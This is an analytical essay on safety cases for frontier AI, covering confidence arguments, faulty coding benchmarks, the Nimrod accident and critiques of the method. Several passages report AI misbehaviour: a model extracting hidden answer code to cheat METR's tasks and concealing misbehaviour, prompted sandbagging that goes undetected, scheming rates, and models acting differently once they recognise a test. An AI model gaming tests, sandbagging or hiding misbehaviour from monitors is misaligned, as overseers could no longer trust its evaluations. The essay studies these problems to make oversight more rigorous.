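Bloomfield and Rushby also want the steps of the argument to be deductive wherever possible, so that the lower claims together guarantee the higher one. In an inductive step they only make it likely, so the step contains an unstated doubt. "We have controlled every hazard on our list, so the system is safe" is inductive. Adding the side-claim that the list is complete makes it deductive and gives critics something specific to challenge. While a case is unfinished, a developer can add an unsupported side-claim that reads "something missing here" as a reminder. Adding a side-claim doesn't make the hazard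 list any more complete, but it moves the doubt from the step into a premise, where people can see it.

Some doubts survive every investigation. Engineers may design a system to withstand two faults, with good evidence that two is enough for any expected mission, and the system may still meet a third. Bloomfield and Rushby grade such residual doubts by the risk they pose, meaning their likelihood multiplied by their consequences:

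- **Significant:** the risk from this one doubt is above the threshold for concern, so the developer has to remove or reduce it.
- **Minor:** the risk is below the threshold, but many such doubts could exceed it together, so somebody has to keep track of the total.
- **Negligible:** even all the doubts of this kind together stay below the threshold.

Suppose the threshold is a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident per year. A doubt that adds 1 in 100,000 is minor, but 50 of them could add up to 1 in 2,000. Bloomfield and Rushby's own example is software that analyses code automatically and leaves many alarms for people to clear by hand. Each reviewing mistake might cause trouble very rarely, but all of them together might cause it too often.

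A developer can also end a chain by citing established knowledge from outside the safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby adapt an example from Holloway, where a father wants to know whether his son's friend Tim is a safe driver. The argument might cite Tim's licence, his clean record, his reputation and the lack of any upset in his life. To justify choosing these four facts, someone could write all the research on young male drivers into the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby would instead refer to a separate "theory" of the subject, which specialists have developed and reviewed. The argument then only has to support the claims that the theory is credible and that it applies to Tim.

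A good standard can work in the same way. The theory behind it can still be questioned, but specialists can deal with those questions once for many safety cases. Aircraft software has such theories, for instance about what can be inferred about the code from a certain measure of test coverage. Elicitation guidelines for language models don't yet have a comparable theory to support them, so a developer who cites them still has to show that they work.

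### A separate argument about confidence

The main argument soon becomes unreadable if a developer answers every doubt within it. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) attributes this to a loose rule of including anything that might bear on safety. It proposes two arguments, connected by labelled markers in the diagram. The safety argument contains only claims about hazards and how the system controls them. The confidence argument gives reasons to trust each inference, piece of context (such as the hazard list) and item of evidence in the safety argument.

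Their example is a hypothetical insulin pump. The top of the safety argument is short: the pump is adequately safe for routine use because it adequately controls the risks of low blood sugar, high blood sugar, electric shock, infection and allergic reaction. This relies on the pump's design document, so there is a marker beside the document. The confidence argument attached to it deals with doubts such as these:

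- The word processor may have corrupted the document. Nobody has reported such a fault, and tests of the finished pump would reveal a wrong description.
- The safety argument may refer to the wrong version of the document.
- A patient may have altered the pump, so that the document no longer describes it. There are no reports of this, and the pump's own checks would probably detect it.

A doctor who wants to know how the pump prevents low blood sugar can follow the safety argument without reading about the word processor, and an auditor who worries about the document knows where to find that material.

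Each confidence argument must show that there are grounds for the assertion, that the developer has identified the remaining gaps in knowledge, and that those gaps are tolerable. The search for grounds may stop when no reasonable observer would deny that the cited document is positive evidence. Even weak evidence meets this test, so confidence in the assertion depends mostly on the argument about the gaps.

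The split between the safety argument and the confidence argument also limits how a certificate can be used. Hawkins and colleagues allow only claims about the system and its parts in the safety argument. A certificate for the developer's management system could therefore appear only in the confidence argument, as a reason to trust a particular piece of evidence, and not as a direct reason to think that the system controls a hazard.

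When the confidence argument is separate from the safety argument, a busy executive may read only the safety argument and skip the doubts. Several lines of the safety argument may also depend on the same weak point, which people can easily miss if they examine each marker separately. Hawkins and colleagues therefore recommend checking the whole confidence argument for shared weaknesses.

### Effort in proportion to the risk

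Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could often keep producing evidence forever. They would tolerate a gap if the effort already spent on it reflects the risk it poses. That risk depends on how likely the assertion is to be false and how much that would weaken the safety argument. The doubt about the word processor is unlikely to prove correct, and would weaken the argument little if it did.

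Lower stakes may allow a different kind of evidence as well as less of it. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of replacing automated code analysis with human inspection. The developer then has to show that the inspectors are good at finding faults instead of showing that the analysis tool is sound, so the chain of evidence may cost less to produce without being any shorter.

When there are more doubts than a team can investigate, someone has to decide which to investigate first. Barrett and colleagues would consider how much each doubt could lower confidence in the top claim, whether it could break the logic of the argument, how likely it is to be right, and how much work it would take to resolve.

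Proportionality is circular, though, because it requires an estimate of the risk, which the safety case is supposed to provide. A developer who wrongly believes that a model is harmless will find every further check disproportionate. Basing the effort on the worst effect a failure could have, as DO-178C does for aircraft software, avoids much of this problem because the developer's optimism about likelihood matters less. But for a model that might help someone kill thousands of people, severity alone almost never justifies stopping early. Barrett and colleagues accept that the most critical systems may always need the maximum effort.

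### Which assumptions are safe?

A developer can also state that a claim is an assumption. Eliminative argumentation, a method that builds confidence by removing doubts one by one, has a marker for this. According to *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024), "Assumed OK" marks a doubt whose resolution people consider obvious. Readers can then see where the argument stopped, and object if there is no good reason to consider the resolution obvious.

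Goemans and colleagues leave three claims in their cyber template as assumptions without evidence:

| Claim | What it asserts | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| C2.x | Conventional and novel attacks together include every cyberattack that could matter | Logical truth, provided that "novel" means "not conventional" |
| C5.x | The choice of tasks and the pass marks are the only aspects of the proxy tasks that matter | Completeness |
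| C8.x | Poor elicitation by the evaluators and deliberate underperformance by the model are the only key sources of a misleadingly low score | Completeness |

C2.x may safely end a chain, because every attack is either conventional or not, and no future discovery could change that. The insulin pump's doses can be divided similarly into those the patient commanded and those the patient did not. Hawkins and colleagues point out that the definitions still need support. If an attacker triggers a dose over the pump's Bluetooth connection, the definition has to make clear whether that dose counts as commanded.

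A logical truth is also easy to establish because it contains no information about the world. Every attack that nobody foresaw counts as "novel", so any doubt about those attacks is doubt about the claim that novel attacks pose no unacceptable risk. Covering every attack doesn't settle whether two acceptable risks are still acceptable when added together. Goemans and colleagues assume so in a footnote to a similar example.

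A single discovery could refute C5.x or C8.x. Goemans and colleagues themselves raise a possible refutation of C5.x, which is that separate scores may not reveal what a model can do when it combines several skills. That is arguably a problem with how evaluators add up the scores, even if they chose good tasks and pass marks. C8.x could be refuted if someone invents a new technique for drawing out abilities. Evaluators might use every known technique on a model that is holding nothing back and still miss an ability that a technique invented a year later reveals.

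A developer could make C8.x logically true by dividing the causes of a low score into "deliberate" and "not deliberate". But the developer would then have to show that the evaluators had ruled out every cause that was not deliberate, so the doubt would remain. A completeness claim needs evidence about who searched, what method they used, and how much that method has found in similar systems. So does a claim that a standard covers all the hazards of a new product. Goemans and colleagues call uncertainty about completeness "perhaps the core challenge for frontier AI safety cases".

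### Who decides that the search is over?

Developers are badly placed to decide alone where the argument may stop, because they tend to read the evidence in their system's favour. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, identifies this confirmation bias as a weakness of current practice and proposes a process in which developers look for ways the system may not be safe. Bloomfield and Rushby regard competent outside reviewers as a good defence, but observe that they are usually involved only occasionally, and mostly near the end. By then the developer has a finished product and little wish to redesign it. Barrett and colleagues recommend "safety-case red-teamers" from outside the company, whose explicit job is to find flaws in the reasoning.

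Critics can also write their objections into the case. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest asking a different team to write a countercase, which argues that the top claim is false. The team needs only one strong defeater to succeed. If the developer and the evaluators disagree about whether a defeater is real, each side can attach its own argument at the disputed point. Some software already supports this kind of debate. Astah GSN, a commercial tool for drawing safety arguments in Goal Structuring Notation, builds on earlier work in which people could attach arguments for and against a claim.

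A written objection helps only if the answer to it is good. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that superficial arguments and "confidence-inflating" defeaters often undermine the evaluation of safety cases. It recommends recording why each defeater was included or dismissed, along with its possible impact. The reasons matter most for dismissals, because they let a reviewer check whether the developer answered the objection or dismissed it without an answer.

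Some doubts cannot be resolved, but a conservative threshold can allow for them. Goemans and colleagues accept that attackers may have techniques or private data that evaluators lack. A low enough threshold leaves a margin for the model to perform better in an attacker's hands without reaching a dangerous level of ability. Evaluators don't need to know which technique the attacker will use, but the threshold protects only against improvements that fit within that margin.

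The margin may have to be large. On OpenAI's laboratory test, counting refusals as correct raised GPT-6 Astra's score from about 63% to 90%. A cautious evaluator who lowered the pass mark from 80% to 65% would still have accepted the raw score, because it was below 65%. The size of the margin is therefore another claim that needs evidence, such as how far scores rose in the past when evaluators found better methods.

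Bloomfield and Rushby want the evaluators to end by signing a "sentencing statement", which makes a named person answerable for the decision to stop. In it, the evaluators set out their understanding of the system, the doubts they explored, and the evidence that could have disproved the case. They may judge the system safe or unsafe, or conclude that the case is insufficient for a judgement.

### Does "no remaining defeater" mean much for AI?

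A search for doubts that finds none is reassuring only if it would probably have found any that existed. Engineers who look for doubts about aircraft software can draw on decades of accidents and near misses. Frontier models have a short history, and developers discover some of their abilities only after training. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) uses the term "ontological" for defeaters that involve risks nobody has identified or anticipated, and which therefore appear on no checklist.

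Bloomfield and Rushby concede that even for ordinary systems, nobody can be sure of having found every hazard, so a typical safety case amounts to the claim that "we know of no circumstances where it is unsafe". The value of that claim depends on how much the people making it know.

People's sense of which doubts are credible has also changed quickly. Goemans and colleagues could treat sandbagging as hypothetical in 2024, but by 2026 GPT-6 Astra could sandbag without being detected when prompted to. A developer in 2024 could have dismissed the doubt about sandbagging in good faith and satisfied the criterion.

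Defenders of the criterion can reply that some systems would fail it. In their 2020 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby wrote that indefeasibility is lost "when there may be doubts that we do not know about". Taken literally, this would rule out every safety case, since there may always be such doubts. A more workable reading is that nobody should have a good reason to expect important surprises. A conventional airliner might pass that test, but a frontier model released for any use probably would not, because its developers do have reason to expect surprises. To meet the criterion, they would have to make a narrower claim, for instance about a summariser whose output a clinician always checks against the original notes.

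Bloomfield and Rushby also compare the search for defeaters to hazard analysis. People judge a hazard analysis by the track record of the method, the reasons for using it and the care the analysts took, rather than by the number of hazards found. This is a fair standard, but the methods for frontier AI have hardly any track record, so people can judge only the reasons and the care.

Developers could estimate how many flaws reviewers miss by planting known flaws in a safety case and counting how many the reviewers find. They could also have two teams search separately. If one team finds 20 defeaters, the other finds 15, and 10 are the same, a standard estimate from wildlife surveys puts the total at 20 × 15 / 10, or 30. The teams have found 25 between them, so about five remain. This assumes that the teams search independently. If they share the same training and blind spots, they will find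 more of the same defeaters, and the estimate will be too low.

A newer answer is to record what the person approving a system does not understand. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry that developers under time pressure, using AI tools that write coherent documents, can now produce a safety case that nobody properly understands. They propose that the approver write a statement of their own understanding, backed by evidence that the approver can explain the case, reason with it, use it to make predictions, challenge it and revise it. The statement would also list what the approver does not understand and whether that matters. For very advanced AI, they suggest, knowing that nobody can understand the system may itself be useful.

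That is a good reason to refuse or restrict a system, but it adds nothing to the evidence that the system is safe. The researchers tried the method on two scenarios, one of which involved a fictional robotics company deciding whether to let an AI agent write code for its robots. They found that working out what people needed to understand changed the decision, the system and the safety argument. They have not yet tried the proposed tests of understanding in practice, so it is unknown whether an executive who passed them would understand a model well enough to approve it.

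## Where do these arguments break down?

An approver can understand every step of a safety case and still release a dangerous system because the underlying evidence is wrong. Sometimes the test itself is faulty. In 2026, OpenAI found that two widely used tests of programming ability had been marking some of models' correct answers as wrong.

### Faulty tests

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems from real software projects. A model receives a project's code and a description of a fault, and it passes if its repair satisfies tests it cannot see. OpenAI created the set in 2024 from an older collection. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI discarded those the engineers considered unfair. A safety case reviewer who asked for secondary evidence about the test would therefore have received some.

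OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second check. At least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that o3, an older OpenAI model, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests accepted only one particular way of writing the repair. For example, one problem's tests accepted only code with a function called "get_annotation", a name that was not in the description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the description.

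About 82 problems, or 16% of the full set, are flawed. If no model can pass them fairly, the highest fair score is about 84%, and the best score was already 80.9%. A developer could have concluded that models were nearing the limit of their ability when the flawed problems were limiting their scores. That mistake is dangerous in an inability argument because it makes models seem less capable than they are.

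OpenAI also found a reason that scores could be too high. Every leading model it checked could reproduce details of some problems or their official solutions from memory, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. Errors in both directions could therefore affect the same score, and nobody knows how large they are.

OpenAI advised other developers to switch to a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the test's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents and a researcher, who made the final judgement, counted 200 broken tasks, while a separate group of engineers counted 249. Both reviews covered only 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged, so neither count includes flaws that the filter missed.

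The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, about 512 are sound, but a model scoring 80.3% passed 587, so it must have passed at least 75 broken ones. Some of these probably had tests lax enough to pass an incomplete repair. The model may have passed others by copying. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' own histories.

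Three competent engineers reviewed each problem approved for SWE-bench Verified in 2024. The later auditors could also use a strong model's many failed attempts to find problems worth a closer look. Secondary evidence about a test can therefore go out of date as models improve, even if nobody changes the test.

### A result that depends on the scoring rule

METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon. This is the length of task, judged by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate of its time horizon depended mostly on how METR counted such attempts:

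| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably |

Suppose a safety case relied on the claim that a model's time horizon was below 50 hours. The same recorded behaviour would put GPT-5.6 Sol below that limit under the first rule and above it under the other two.

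METR's usual rule makes sense for testing whether a model can do the work as set. It is less suitable for an argument that a model is unable to hack, because breaking into a test's hidden files takes some of the skill that the developer claims the model lacks. Counting the cheating as success is no better, since reading the answer to a long task doesn't show that the model could have done the task. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

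To narrow the range, METR would need more long tasks, with fewer opportunities for cheating. The Decoder reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, so more attempts at the same tasks would not have been enough.

### Models that recognise the test

Even a sound test with a fair scoring rule can mislead if the model behaves differently because it recognises the test. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it by showing 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asking each model which were which. In random pairs of one test transcript and one real transcript, the models rated the test transcript as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among the closed models, the newest from each company did best.

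These figures describe what models can do when asked. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, but this assumes that the models answered honestly, which nobody has tested. The scores also depended partly on which model wrote the transcript, which should have had no effect. The writer's identity accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores, and all six models in one comparison judged transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 to be the most like real use.

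A safety case depends on whether a model changes its behaviour when it recognises that it is being evaluated. The best direct evidence comes from a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen at OpenAI, described in Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). They compared six models in a test of whether models heed warnings and in similar situations from real programming work. The models' written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of cases in real use.

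All six models did worse when they suspected a test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, though most people would expect them to do better. Hsu and Arnesen think the model's guess about the purpose of the test explains the difference. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that they were supposed to heed the warning, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their material. In the second case, they presumably took the warning for one of those instructions. The researchers caution that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately.

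*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports the opposite effect in a small experiment. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a task designed to tempt it into cheating. When one added line said that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The rate for the previous model, Fable 5.1, hardly changed, going from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered one task and took a few days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. Still, they mean that a developer cannot simply assume that tests make models look worse than they are.

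Anthropic looks for awareness of being tested inside its models as well as in what they write. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites the company's figures for the share of audit transcripts in which this awareness appeared to shape a concrete choice: 32% for Claude Opus 5, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. cheema notes that the company gives little indication of whether those choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been, or by how much. The audit results therefore need correcting, but readers can't tell in which direction.

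To check whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour, researchers can suppress the internal signs of that awareness and run the test again. When Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misaligned behaviour became modestly more common, according to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic reported "concerning hints" of awareness but only modest effects on behaviour. These results are useful for the models concerned, but Fable 5.2 suggests that the effect can change sharply between versions.

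An evaluator can also refuse to draw a conclusion. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would be unreliable. This leaves a gap in the safety case, but a visible one. Like the supplier in the recall example, a developer who relies on a test that the model recognises still has to show that the test represents real use.

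### Several results from one source

A long list of evidence can rest on very few independent observations. One set of Anthropic's tests gave a model the opportunity to blackmail someone, attempt a murder or frame a person for financial crimes. Anthropic did not publish Claude Haiku 4.5's full results. It explained that the tests were many similar variants of three scenarios, and that the model had clearly recognised all three as tests (quoted in Willison, 2025). A model that recognised the three scenarios could have recognised nearly all the variants, however many Anthropic ran.

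Outside evaluation can have the same weakness. METR could not rely on its own measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol, so it used the long-term trend in capabilities and other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. It judged from these that the model was not far ahead of others and could not fully automate AI research. That judgement may well be right, but a safety case that listed OpenAI's scores and METR's opinion as separate items would count some of the same evidence twice.

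METR disclosed the limits of its independence. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account, and the company had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR reports that OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but it asks readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

A reviewer can check whether items of evidence depend on the same source by tracing each one back to the people who produced it, the data they used and the program that scored it. If several items share a source, the reviewer should ask how much of the argument would still hold if that source were wrong.

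### Choosing what to test and what to check

A developer that wants to show that its model can't do dangerous tasks benefits when the model fails tests. Suppose the developer could choose among ten reasonable sets of tasks, and a dangerous model had a 20% chance of failing each one. If the results are independent, the model has about an 89% chance of failing at least one set. By reporting only that set, the developer could present a dangerous model as harmless without falsifying anything.

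Deliberate cases are hard to document because outsiders seldom see the tests a company tried and left out. A less deliberate version is easier to see in how people check results. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified examined problems that its model had failed. Companies like to publish high scores on programming tests, so they have a commercial reason to check whether a flawed test caused a failure. On a test of dangerous capability, failure is the convenient result, so the same company has much less reason to investigate it, even though an unfair test does the most harm there.

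A developer could answer the suspicion by listing every test it ran, including the ones it abandoned. Fixing the tasks and pass marks before testing would be a stronger answer, provided nobody had already tried the model on those tasks informally.

### The Nimrod safety case

In 2026, several developers disclosed that evaluations had reached real systems, although their safety arguments depended on those evaluations being isolated. An older case, for an aircraft, is the standard example of a whole safety case built on a false assumption.

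On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review*, the 2009 report of the official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that fuel had most probably overflowed during refuelling and ignited on a very hot air duct. The duct dated from the aircraft's early years, and engineers had added the permanent refuelling equipment about two decades later. Each change had a purpose, but together they put fuel close to a source of ignition.

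In the years before the accident, BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the aircraft for the Ministry of Defence, with another company, QinetiQ, as independent adviser. The safety case was meant to find hazards like this one. Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for some 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. When BAE Systems handed over its work as complete, about 40% of the hazards were still open and another 30% were unclassified.

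The reasoning was circular because people did not look hard for hazards in an aircraft they believed was safe, and the resulting document then served as evidence that it was safe. The aircraft's 30-year service record could not replace an inspection of parts that engineers had altered during that time, even though it looked like independent support. The Ministry would still have passed an audit that checked only whether it had obtained the required safety case.

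Haddon-Cave thought that a careful safety case would have revealed the danger. He proposed keeping the method but shortening the documents and renaming them "risk cases" to direct attention to what could go wrong. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* notes that the Ministry considered and rejected risk cases. It also criticises Clymer and colleagues for proposing to read a risk case alongside a safety case, when Haddon-Cave meant one to replace the other. The paper is right about the history, but it gives no reason why two documents with opposite aims would work badly together.

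### Fallacies in approved arguments

Safety cases other than the Nimrod one have also contained faulty reasoning. William Greenwell, John Knight, Michael Holloway and Jacob Pease examined real safety arguments, including ones for European air traffic management and a nuclear waste repository in Switzerland, and found fallacies in them. *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, which they published in 2006, groups the kinds of fallacy that matter for safety arguments under headings such as circular reasoning, unsupported assertion and omission of key evidence.

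Several of these flaws are easy to recognise in arguments about AI. The claim that "no system that follows our framework is dangerous" is an unsupported assertion until somebody backs it. Reporting a model's score without saying how many requests it refused omits key evidence.

The study covered too few safety cases to show how common fallacies are. It also did not show that any of these systems was unsafe, since a fallacious argument can have a true conclusion. It did show that experienced professionals can write and publish safety arguments with basic errors of reasoning. A checklist of fallacies helps reviewers find such errors, but it helps much less with a false premise in a valid argument. If the Nimrod safety case had contained the argument "we have identified and controlled every fire hazard, so fire is not an unacceptable risk", the logic would have been valid even though the premise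 was false.

### Does the format encourage bias?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that asking people to show that a system is safe encourages confirmation bias in even careful authors, because the task directs them to favourable evidence. She wants engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe, early enough to change the design.

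The Nimrod supports Leveson's argument, and more evidence of the usual kind would not have helped. A team that believes its aircraft is safe can keep adding documents without ever looking at the duct. The main reply is that a safety case need not be used alone. Hazard analysis already starts from what could go wrong, and remedies such as written counter-arguments assign someone to attack the conclusion. But proposing those remedies means accepting Leveson's point that the format doesn't produce enough doubt by itself.

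Compliance with a standard is open to the same bias. A manufacturer that wants a certificate looks for evidence that it meets each requirement, and the requirements may not mention the hazard. Leveson's criticism is therefore more a reason to search for hazards under either system than a reason to prefer certificates.

METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol shows how hard it can be to say what would count against a conclusion. The model cheated and concealed misbehaviour, sometimes openly. METR was reassured that OpenAI had detected this, because OpenAI's monitoring would probably catch worse behaviour too. But METR might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection.

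Both inferences are reasonable, but together they let a developer find reassurance in both good and bad behaviour. A developer can avoid this by assessing separately whether the monitors work and whether the model behaves well. Open misbehaviour is evidence that the monitors can catch that kind of misbehaviour, but it is also evidence against the claim that the model behaves well. To learn whether the monitors would catch a model that hides its misbehaviour, someone has to train or prompt a model to hide it and count how often the monitors catch it.

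### Do safety cases make systems safer?

Leveson also objected that advocates had produced little evidence that safety cases work. Buhl et al. and Habli et al. both acknowledge that the evidence is still limited.

Wide use of a method is not much of a substitute for evidence that it works. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* cites a 2014 finding that three-quarters of British military aircraft had safety cases written in Goal Structuring Notation. This shows that the notation was accepted, but the flawed safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft, had been accepted too.

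The effect of safety cases is hard to isolate in accident records, which is the same difficulty Graydon and Holloway described for software standards. Britain required safety cases for offshore installations from 1992, after the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988 and killed 167 people. But responsibility for offshore safety also moved to a different regulator, and companies changed their equipment and procedures. If accidents then became rarer, nobody could say how much of the improvement was due to the written argument.

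An experiment could answer the narrower question of whether a structured argument helps reviewers find faults. Researchers could take systems with known hidden faults and give two groups of reviewers the same evidence, one as a structured argument and the other as an ordinary technical file. If the first group found more of the faults, that would show the structure is useful for review. If it found fewer, perhaps because a well-organised argument is persuasive, Leveson would have strong support. The experiment would not test the other supposed benefit, that writing the argument makes developers build a safer system.

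Goemans and colleagues accept that some claims in their cyber template could turn out to be false and that nobody could yet write a complete safety case for a frontier model. They defend the template because they expect even an imperfect safety case to be more rigorous than the implicit argument developers already rely on. That is a good reason to write the argument down, but it gives a regulator no reason to trust the conclusion.

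### The York criticism of frontier safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by researchers at the University of York, accepts safety cases in general but criticises AI researchers for using the term without adopting enough of the method. Many proposals for frontier AI start with a finished model and assess whether it is safe to release. In aerospace, the paper argues, a system is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and "not because when planes are tested they do not crash".

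The paper also finds a missing step in the cyber template. Goemans and colleagues support the claim about novel attacks with evidence of monitoring and response procedures, but they don't argue that these procedures make the risk acceptable. The criticism is sound, because an unwritten step can hide a lot of doubt, as it did in the seven-day example from Barrett and colleagues.

The top claim in the York researchers' own case study is that a frontier system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Under that claim, the case study considers two hazardous events: the model helps someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or it only appears to share its developers' aims (deceptive alignment). The argument for each event covers controls during development, at deployment and afterwards.

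The paper sketches how the reasoning might go for weapons. A model learns dangerous facts from its training data, which contains too much material for developers to remove them all. Developers can train the model on people's ratings of its answers, but this is imperfect, so they add deliberative alignment, in which the model learns to reason about written safety rules before it answers. A named risk owner then decides whether to accept the remaining risk, including side effects such as a greater tendency to flatter users.

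This improves on a single test before release because it records decisions while developers can still change them easily. A company that considers weapons risks before training can filter its data, which is much harder to do afterwards. The sketch also makes one person responsible for the remaining risk.

Frontier safety cases still need the evidence they lack. Careful decisions during development make an aircraft safe because engineers know a lot about how design choices affect the chance of failure. Developers of language models know much less about how changes in training affect behaviour. A list of controls therefore supports a claim about the development process, but someone still has to show that the controls work on this model. The case study draws its evidence from published research, much of it on other models, so each piece of evidence also needs a claim that it applies to this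 one.

The problem is most serious for deceptive alignment. The paper cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which deliberative alignment cut the rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. If the training also made models better at recognising tests, the real reduction could be smaller. The York researchers would presumably agree that this needs checking, but their structure includes no specific way to check it.

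Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has a different objection, which is that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they make people reason worse. He thinks developers should concentrate on gathering evidence and should publish risk reports. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* argues in reply that a proper safety case involves gathering evidence about risk throughout development, and that Greenblatt is really describing "paper safety", the rubber-stamping that Haddon-Cave condemned.

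The reply is effective against the claim that the method requires bad reasoning, but less effective against the worry about how companies will use it. If a safety case has to conclude "safe enough" before a product can go on sale, its writers are under pressure to reach that conclusion, whatever the textbooks recommend. A risk report can succeed even if it concludes that the risk is high. Anthropic's Risk Reports already combine the two approaches by arguing for explicit claims about how large each risk is. That seems better than either a bare list of test results or a case whose conclusion the company chose in advance.

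### Which failures would more evidence have prevented?

Further evidence eventually exposed the faults in SWE-bench Verified. Gathering it meant reading failed attempts and checking whether the answers were actually wrong. A developer could do the same for any dangerous-capability test before relying on a low score, at a small cost compared with training the model. People could also have found the Nimrod's fire hazard by examining the aircraft and its maintenance history instead of adding documents to the file.

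More evidence of the kind available for GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon would only have documented the problem. Reporting all three figures was honest and useful because it stopped readers from trusting the 11.3-hour figure, but it did not show what the model could do. Similarly, disclosing that a company had the right to block an evaluator's conclusions gives readers reason to be careful without showing whether the evaluator missed anything.

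Evaluation awareness falls between these cases. Comparing tests with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, can show how far a test misleads about common behaviour such as ignoring warnings, but only once people are using the model. For a catastrophic action that a model might take once in a million tasks, there may be no real cases to compare. Then, even if a developer reports that awareness of the test influenced 43% of its audit transcripts, a reviewer will not know what the model would have done if it had thought the situation was real.
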